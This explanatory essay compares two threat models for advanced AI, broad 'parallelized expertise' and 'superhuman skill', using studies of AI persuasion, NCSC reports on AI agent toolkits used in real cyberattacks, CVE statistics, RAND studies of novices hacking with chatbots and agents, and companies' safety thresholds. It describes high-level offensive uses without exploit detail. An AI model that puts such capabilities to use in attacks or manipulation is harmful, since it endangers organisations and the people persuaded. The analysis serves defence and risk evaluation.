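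This is the AI's largest lead over professionals, and the number of claims may not explain it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found in one of two experiments that conversations with AI made people, on average, 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Even so, it raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which combined all the others.

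One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other eight, which may be too few to detect a moderate link between attitudes and actions. Still, the main evidence that AI's advantage comes from volume is about attitudes, and nobody repeated the donation experiment with an AI restricted to human speed. If a restricted AI still raised three times as much as the canvassers, speed could not explain the difference, and the case for greater skill would be much stronger. The canvassers might also do better face to face, as they normally work, or when asking for more than a £1 bonus the donor had just received.

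Most of the effect on attitudes fades. In the 2025 study, about 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than five points to 1.5. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

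### OpenAI's percentile test

OpenAI once had a numerical standard for superhuman persuasion. Its *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test based on r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The original posters never saw the models' replies, so the evaluators didn't know how the posters would have reacted to them.

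The model's percentile was the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI's models at the time, including GPT-4o and o1, scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th.

A model at the 95th percentile would still be less persuasive than one in 20 human replies. In a forum with 4 million members, many people could write more persuasively than the model. On the Levels of AGI scale, the model would rank as "Expert", two levels below "Superhuman".

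The threshold could also be too strict, because ratings vary with the evaluator's mood and opinions. If model and human ratings followed normal distributions with the same spread, a model would need an average rating 2.3 standard deviations above the human average to win 95% of comparisons. More randomness in the ratings widens that spread, which makes the threshold harder to reach, even for the world's best writer. The test also didn't measure persuasion directly, because evaluators judged whether a reply seemed persuasive and nobody recorded whether it changed their minds.

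OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, published in early 2025, reported the same range of scores and said the company was reconsidering its approach, because real influence also depends on how widely and how often people see the content. That April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, so the 95th percentile was no longer a risk threshold.

### Who was missing

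The 2026 experiments used better human persuaders than the forum test, but not the most persuasive people alive. Competitive debaters train to win over judges, which is different from changing a stranger's mind on a policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. So might a friend or doctor the listener already trusts, or anyone speaking aloud. Trials also often assign persuaders a position. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders had to argue against their own first answer 48% of the time, a task that probably suits people less well than models.

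*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites findings that models can out-persuade both political consultants and paid amateurs, but notes that most of this research is limited to public policy and to listeners from the US and UK.

Finding the best persuaders is hard because no one keeps a ranking like the one in chess. One conversation is weak evidence of a persuader's skill, since most of the variation comes from the listener. Suppose the change in a listener's rating has a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would need about 180 conversations, or more than 40 hours at 14 minutes each, to show with reasonable confidence that one persuader is 3 points better than average. Screening a thousand candidates this way would take over 40,000 hours.

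A test of superhuman skill would also need a task that no human persuader can do, and nobody knows of one. Mathematicians could point to the Riemann hypothesis long before a machine proved it, but there is no list of people whom the best persuaders have failed to persuade. OpenAI's first framework did describe such a task. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, its "Critical" level for persuasion required content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. An average shift of 14 points on a 100-point scale, most of which disappears within a year, falls far short of that level.

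To make the task harder, researchers could recruit people with a firm but harmless opinion, have several proven persuaders talk to each of them, and keep only those who did not change their minds. They would then randomly assign these holdouts to an AI or a new human expert. The new experts are an essential comparison because some holdouts would be persuaded by the next person regardless, just as a sixth biologist might answer a question that five had failed. If the AI persuaded many holdouts, and the new experts persuaded almost none even with a team helping them write, that would be evidence of superhuman skill.

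In a hacking test, an evaluator can restore a computer to its original state and attack it a hundred times. A persuasion trial can't be repeated this way because a person remembers the first conversation, so researchers can measure only averages over many people. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone shifted by 14, or that a fifth of people shifted by 70 and the rest didn't change.

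### Strength and reach

The total effect of a campaign is roughly the number of conversations multiplied by the average shift in each. Suppose 100 canvassers each hold 25 conversations a day for 40 days and shift people by an average of 7 points, about as much as the canvassers in the 2026 experiments did. The table compares these 100 canvassers with two imaginary AI systems.

| Persuader | Conversations | Average shift | Total shift |
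|---|---|---|---|
| 100 canvassers | 100,000 | 7 points | 700,000 points |
| AI with twice the strength, same reach | 100,000 | 14 points | 1.4 million points |
| AI with the same strength, 100 times the reach | 10 million | 7 points | 70 million points |

Doubling the effect of each conversation doubles the total effect. An AI no more persuasive than a canvasser can have a hundred times the canvassers' total effect if enough people talk to it, which requires only parallelized expertise. The gap between AI and professionals in the 2026 experiments corresponds to the second row.

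The third row assumes that 10 million people will each spend about 14 minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. Participants did so because researchers paid them about £12 an hour. At that rate, 10 million conversations would cost £28 million (£2.80 each) before any spending on the AI, and running more copies of a model doesn't create more willing listeners. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments that put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Chatbots and traditional methods were about equally persuasive, but traditional methods were easier to scale up.

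Reaching many people does not help someone who needs to persuade one particular person, such as the only official who can approve a decision. The persuasiveness of a single conversation matters most then, and an average over thousands of strangers in an online survey is a poor guide to it.

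## How the difference changes threat models

Parallelized expertise and superhuman skill call for different threat models. A threat model is an account, used by security planners, of who might do harm, by what route and with what resources, and what would stop them. Hackers, like persuaders, can have a large effect through reach or through strength. An AI system with ordinary hacking skill can cause enormous losses by attacking thousands of organisations, while breaking into even one very well-protected network may take more skill than any human attacker has.

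### The attacks investigators have seen

Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", toolkits that let AI agents carry out attacks. Developers originally made the toolkits so organisations could test their own defences, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers now combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers reportedly used the best-known toolkit, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

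The agents work faster and search more exhaustively than human attackers who lack such tools, learn from their failures at once, and cost little to run in large numbers. But the NCSC found they exploited no new weaknesses and had no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though future toolkits may be stealthier. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but anyone who looked in the right place could have found it too.

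The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of attack, which is a pattern of parallelized expertise. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes a case in which one capable person broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The attacker directed every stage but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and refine exploits, work that might otherwise have needed a team.

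Known attacks are a biased sample because they include only those that somebody noticed. Suppose defenders notice 80% of attacks that use familiar techniques but only 20% of those that use unknown ones. If one attack in ten used an unknown technique, only about one in 37 of the noticed attacks would. The cheap open models used in these attacks are also weaker than the best models, so the attacks are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

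The NCSC's tone changed within a week, after OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. The two posts are consistent, because the November one described attacks that had already happened and the December one responded to a test of newer models.

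### Twice as many flaws

Each publicly disclosed flaw normally gets a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people using AI to search for flaws. It knows of attacks on 1,363 of the 2026 flaws and says the share exploited has stayed at about 1.4%.

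If the number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number they exploit also doubles. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Cisco's research unit Talos, in which published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rose 37%. By that measure, the exploited share fell by about a third. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the 2025 total.

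By all three counts, exploitation appears to have grown, but no faster than disclosure. However, the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, deliberately leaves out the ratio of exploited to published flaws. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Catalogues of exploited flaws also date each entry by when it was listed, so this year's entries can include old flaws. In the first week of September, sensors recorded attempts to exploit a flaw published in 2017.

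Microsoft's monthly security updates show the same gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. The updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June. The October update covered 1,415, and Talos reported on the day of its release that attackers had already exploited only one of them. This suggests that few of the flaws were zero-days in criminal use, but it can't show how many flaws attackers exploited after Microsoft published the fixes.

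Attackers are exploiting published flaws sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's analysts, quoted by Greig, attribute the rise in exploitation to rapid use of dangerous known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix to see what the developers changed. This fits Semgrep's finding that models identify a flaw far more easily once they know which function to read.

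In one of Google's examples, defenders used an AI research agent to find a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and the public learned of it in February. A group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days, and five more groups were doing so within a week. The attackers didn't need the skill to find the flaw because the defenders had already found it.

### Finding outruns fixing

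Finding flaws protects users only if someone confirms the flaws, fixes them and gets people to install the fixes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of searching. People had been able to review only about 6,000.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. By early November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings, with 217 (0.6%) marked as fixed. That percentage is misleading because most of the findings were probably candidates that nobody had yet checked. The record also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own software and quietly fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism holds and some misreads Anthropic's figures.

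By the end of November, the figures had improved, but most of the vulnerabilities still had no confirmed fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. Attackers don't seem to have exploited many flaws like these yet. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a similar rate for AI-discovered flaws in general.

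A modest rise in reports can overwhelm a small team. Maintainers who can check 25 reports a month keep up if they receive 20, but if they receive 40, their backlog grows by 15 a month. In response, the curl project has handled minor flaws in public since 26 October and accepted only serious ones in private. KIberblick reports that over 90% of curl's submissions in recent years fell below that threshold. More volunteers can now help check the minor flaws, but attackers can read the reports too.

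Defenders also have to decide which fixes to install first. CISA's June 2026 directive to US government agencies bases deadlines on four questions: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Automation matters especially with parallelized expertise, because an attack that runs without a person can reach every exposed system at once.

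Talos expects the surge in flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. Evaluators could then test for depth by giving a stronger model code that earlier models had searched with large budgets until they stopped finding flaws. If the stronger model found many more serious flaws, its advantage could not come from searching neglected code. The test would have to exclude new code, which adds new flaws.

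### RAND's two studies of novices

Parallelized expertise is most worrying if people without expertise can use it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out whether they can. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants of varying skill three sequences of hacking challenges. A randomly chosen half could use leading 2025 chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

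The chatbots made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points higher for technically trained participants. Novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI. Few of these differences were statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a real benefit. If each group had 40 novices, and 20% finished without AI and 38% with it, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 13.

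Novices gained most on the first questions of a sequence, so the chatbots may have helped people get started more than they helped with the attack itself. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half met at least one, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times.

A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

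The second study had no new human participants, so it estimates what a novice could do with the agent instead of measuring it. It also changed two things at once. The models were newer, and they ran as agents, which carry out an attack themselves, whereas a chatbot user has to understand the advice and follow it. One agent also saved time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. Despite these limits, by April 2026 anyone who could install one program could solve challenges that had defeated almost everyone with eight hours and a chatbot.

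The result also weakens CSIS's argument that moderately skilled groups gain more from AI than beginners do because beginners can't recognise mistakes in a model's code. An agent runs its own code and retries when it fails, so the beginner has less to judge. Skilled groups may still have an advantage against real targets, since RAND's challenges had planted solutions and no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests with defenders who detect and respond to attacks.

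### Two threat models

The two threat models give different answers to the questions a defender has to ask.

| Question | Parallelized expertise | Superhuman skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains most? | Attackers who lacked skilled people | Anyone with the model, including the best experts |
| Which limit disappears? | The shortage and cost of skilled work | The limit of what any expert can do |
| Are known defences and human red teams a fair test? | Yes, if the tests are extensive enough | No |
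| What can monitoring recognise? | Familiar techniques in greater numbers | Perhaps only the effects of an attack |
| Can defenders use the same capability? | Yes, though checking and fixing take people | Only with an equally skilled model and a workable fix |

Irregular argues that many organisations have been implicitly relying on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees has little to fear from an expert intruder, however weak its defences, because experts have more valuable targets. Parallelized expertise removes that protection. It also undermines the plans of large organisations, which assume a limited number of serious attacks and alarms to investigate.

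*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure the change. The Google DeepMind researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they looked for the bottleneck, the stage where an attacker most needs time, money or expertise. They propose tracking the cost of a representative "basket" of attacks, much as economists track the price of a basket of groceries to measure inflation.

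Such an index would measure parallelized expertise well, but it would not work as well for superhuman skill, because an attack that nobody could carry out before has no earlier price for comparison. Rodriguez and colleagues also distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Both can be parallelized expertise, since a beginner who gains a professional's abilities can do only what professionals already could. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models mainly added speed and scale.

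A red team is a group of experts that an organisation hires to attack its own systems. If attackers have parallelized expertise, the red team's findings are a fair guide to the kinds of attack to expect, but one short exercise is no longer enough. A team with a 5% chance of getting in will usually fail, but an equally skilled AI system that makes 50 attempts will probably succeed. The organisation can respond by running a comparable model against its own systems many times. If attackers have superhuman skill, even 50 failures by human teams would be poor evidence that the organisation's systems are safe.

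Monitoring depends partly on recognising what attackers usually do, which works against parallelized expertise as long as defenders can handle the number of alarms. An attacker with superhuman skill might get in by a route that no alarm covers, but would still want to copy files, create accounts or switch something off, and defenders can watch for those actions. CSIS makes the related point that each link in a chain of exploits gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

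AI makes attackers harder to identify. CSIS notes that it can remove the habits of language and coding that investigators use to link an attack to a group. Parallelized expertise removes another clue, because investigators can no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a wealthy state was responsible.

### Can defenders use the same models?

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run because developers will use AI to find and fix flaws before releasing software, much as Mozilla hopes. But he expects a more dangerous period first, because some systems can't be updated and many owners don't update the rest.

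Defenders can't simply copy attackers' methods, according to Dave Chismon of the NCSC. He points out that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defenders often have no clear sign of success (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders also work on the live systems they are protecting. A bad fix can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack can, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

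Repeated attempts are most useful to attackers because they can reliably tell whether an attempt worked and lose little when one fails. Defenders often lack both advantages, which favours attackers even when both sides have the same model. This imbalance arises mostly when defenders are operating a live network. When they search source code for flaws, they can test a finding on a private copy just as an attacker would.

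Access to a model matters more if its skill is superhuman, because defenders without an equally skilled model could not find the same flaws by hiring experts. Early access would therefore help defenders more, provided that they could fix what they found. They can repair a coding error in days, but fixing a weakness in the mathematics of widely used cryptography, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, may mean replacing a standard in millions of devices.

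### A worked example

If an attack on an ordinary company takes $20,000 of expert labour and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs the attacker $200,000 on average. An attacker who can extort only $50,000 from each victim would lose money, so the attacks don't happen. If AI makes the same attack a hundred times cheaper, an attempt costs $200 and a success $2,000. Attackers who try each of 100,000 such companies once would break into 10,000 of them. At a cost of $100,000 per victim, the losses total $1 billion.

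In another scenario, 20 organisations run vital systems, such as payment networks. They already follow good security practice, and all rely on one protection that no expert has ever defeated. An attacker's model finds a way through it, and the attacker uses the method on all 20 before anyone notices. Each loses $50 million, for the same total of $1 billion.

Defenders can cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on the 100,000 companies from 10% to 0.1% with basic measures, such as installing software updates promptly and managing passwords better. They can also add a second, independent barrier at the 20 vital organisations, which stops nine in ten intruders who get past the basic measures. The table shows the losses in each case.

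| What defenders add | Ordinary attacks become 100 times cheaper | One attack defeats the trusted protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Basic measures at 100,000 companies | $10 million | $1 billion |
| A second barrier at 20 organisations | $1 billion | $100 million |

The $10 million figure alone understates the effect of the basic measures, because they also bring the average cost of a success back up to $200,000, which makes attacking the companies unprofitable again. Defenders can cancel a hundredfold fall in the price of an attempt by making each attempt a hundred times less likely to work, without having to stop every attack.

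The figure for the second barrier is less certain. A model skilled enough to defeat a protection that every expert trusted may also defeat the next one, and nobody could test this beforehand with human attackers. The most dependable barriers don't rely on outwitting the intruder. A network attack can't reach a backup on a disconnected disk, however clever the attacker is, and a mechanical limit can stop a valve from opening too far, whatever command the software sends.

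A hundredfold fall in price is plausible. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra success on Zero Energy cost about as much as an hour of an expert's time. The success rates and losses here are invented, though. Real attackers might also face both situations at once, with one model carrying out thousands of routine attacks and occasionally finding something new.

### Safety frameworks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for what a model can do before they add safeguards or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compared its members' thresholds for hacking. Most cover both helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and carrying out whole attacks without human help.

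OpenAI's two upper levels come closest to separating scale from depth. The High level nearly matches the definition of parallelized expertise, since it applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is rated Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a goal.

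In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting the stored model and monitoring everything it does with tools. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk.

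A Critical rating doesn't establish superhuman skill. Elite human teams also find zero-days in hardened systems, and a model that matched them without supervision across many systems could meet the first half of the definition through parallelized expertise alone. The second half requires "novel" strategies, but Heelan's QuickJS exploit was novel even though it used familiar techniques. The definition doesn't require that the best experts have failed.

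A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets. The first condition describes expertise reaching more people, and the second is closer to an advance on what experts could already do. Because either condition is enough, a defender couldn't tell from the rating alone which threat to prepare for.

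The first "uplift" level for cyberattacks in Google DeepMind's framework depends on whether the model's help with high-impact attacks would add severe expected harm. Thousands of ordinary attacks or one extraordinary attack could meet it. That standard works for deciding whether to restrict a model, but it gives defenders less guidance on what to prepare for.

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and new biological weapons. This resembles the distinction between parallelized expertise and superhuman skill, but the thresholds depend on whether a weapon is new rather than how hard it is to make. A group of ordinary specialists might be able to design something new, while some known weapons are very hard to produce. The separate thresholds are still useful to defenders, because authorities can stockpile vaccines and prepare tests for a known disease but not for an unknown one.

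The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks mostly cover low-skilled attackers and include little about what the most capable groups could do with AI. Superhuman skill would matter most for those groups. A model that only matches the best state hackers would give them little beyond extra labor, but one that surpasses them would let them attack targets they had given up on. The forum also leaves open how to compare a small benefit to many novices with a large benefit to a single attacker.

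### If scale is enough to do the harm

In the worked example, the losses are the same whether the model has parallelized expertise or superhuman skill, so one could conclude that the distinction doesn't matter in practice. A company that waits for proof of superhuman skill before adding safeguards may add them only after cheap, ordinary attacks have done the damage. The proof would also be slow and expensive to get, since even one careful comparison with human teams could cost millions.

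CSIS similarly argues that defenders who worry about hypothetical AI zero-days while neglecting familiar attacks are preparing for "the wrong fight", and it advises policymakers against building policy around speculative worst cases. The attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn support the warning to defenders. The case for the policy advice is weaker than it was in the spring, when CSIS could still call autonomous attacks "largely aspirational".

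The objection is right that nobody should delay action until the question is settled. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High. According to Irregular, the company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. Some defences are also worth having under either threat model. Disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online protects it from both a thousand mediocre attackers and one brilliant one. Dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others also helps against both.

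But defenders have limited money and staff, and in the example, choosing the wrong defence saves nothing, so what they should buy next depends on which threat they face. Against parallelized expertise, another million dollars might go to people who check reports and repair open-source software, or to automatic updates for small companies that can't afford a security team. Against superhuman skill, the money might be better spent on replacing a protection that everyone depends on, or on keeping vital services running after that protection fails.

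The two threats also differ in how early defenders must prepare. A company can respond to many ordinary attacks after they begin, because it can install an update within hours of an attack on someone else. Replacing a cryptographic standard or redesigning a power station's controls takes years. If governments wait until investigators have confirmed an attack that no expert could have carried out, they will start these slower projects only after such attacks have begun.
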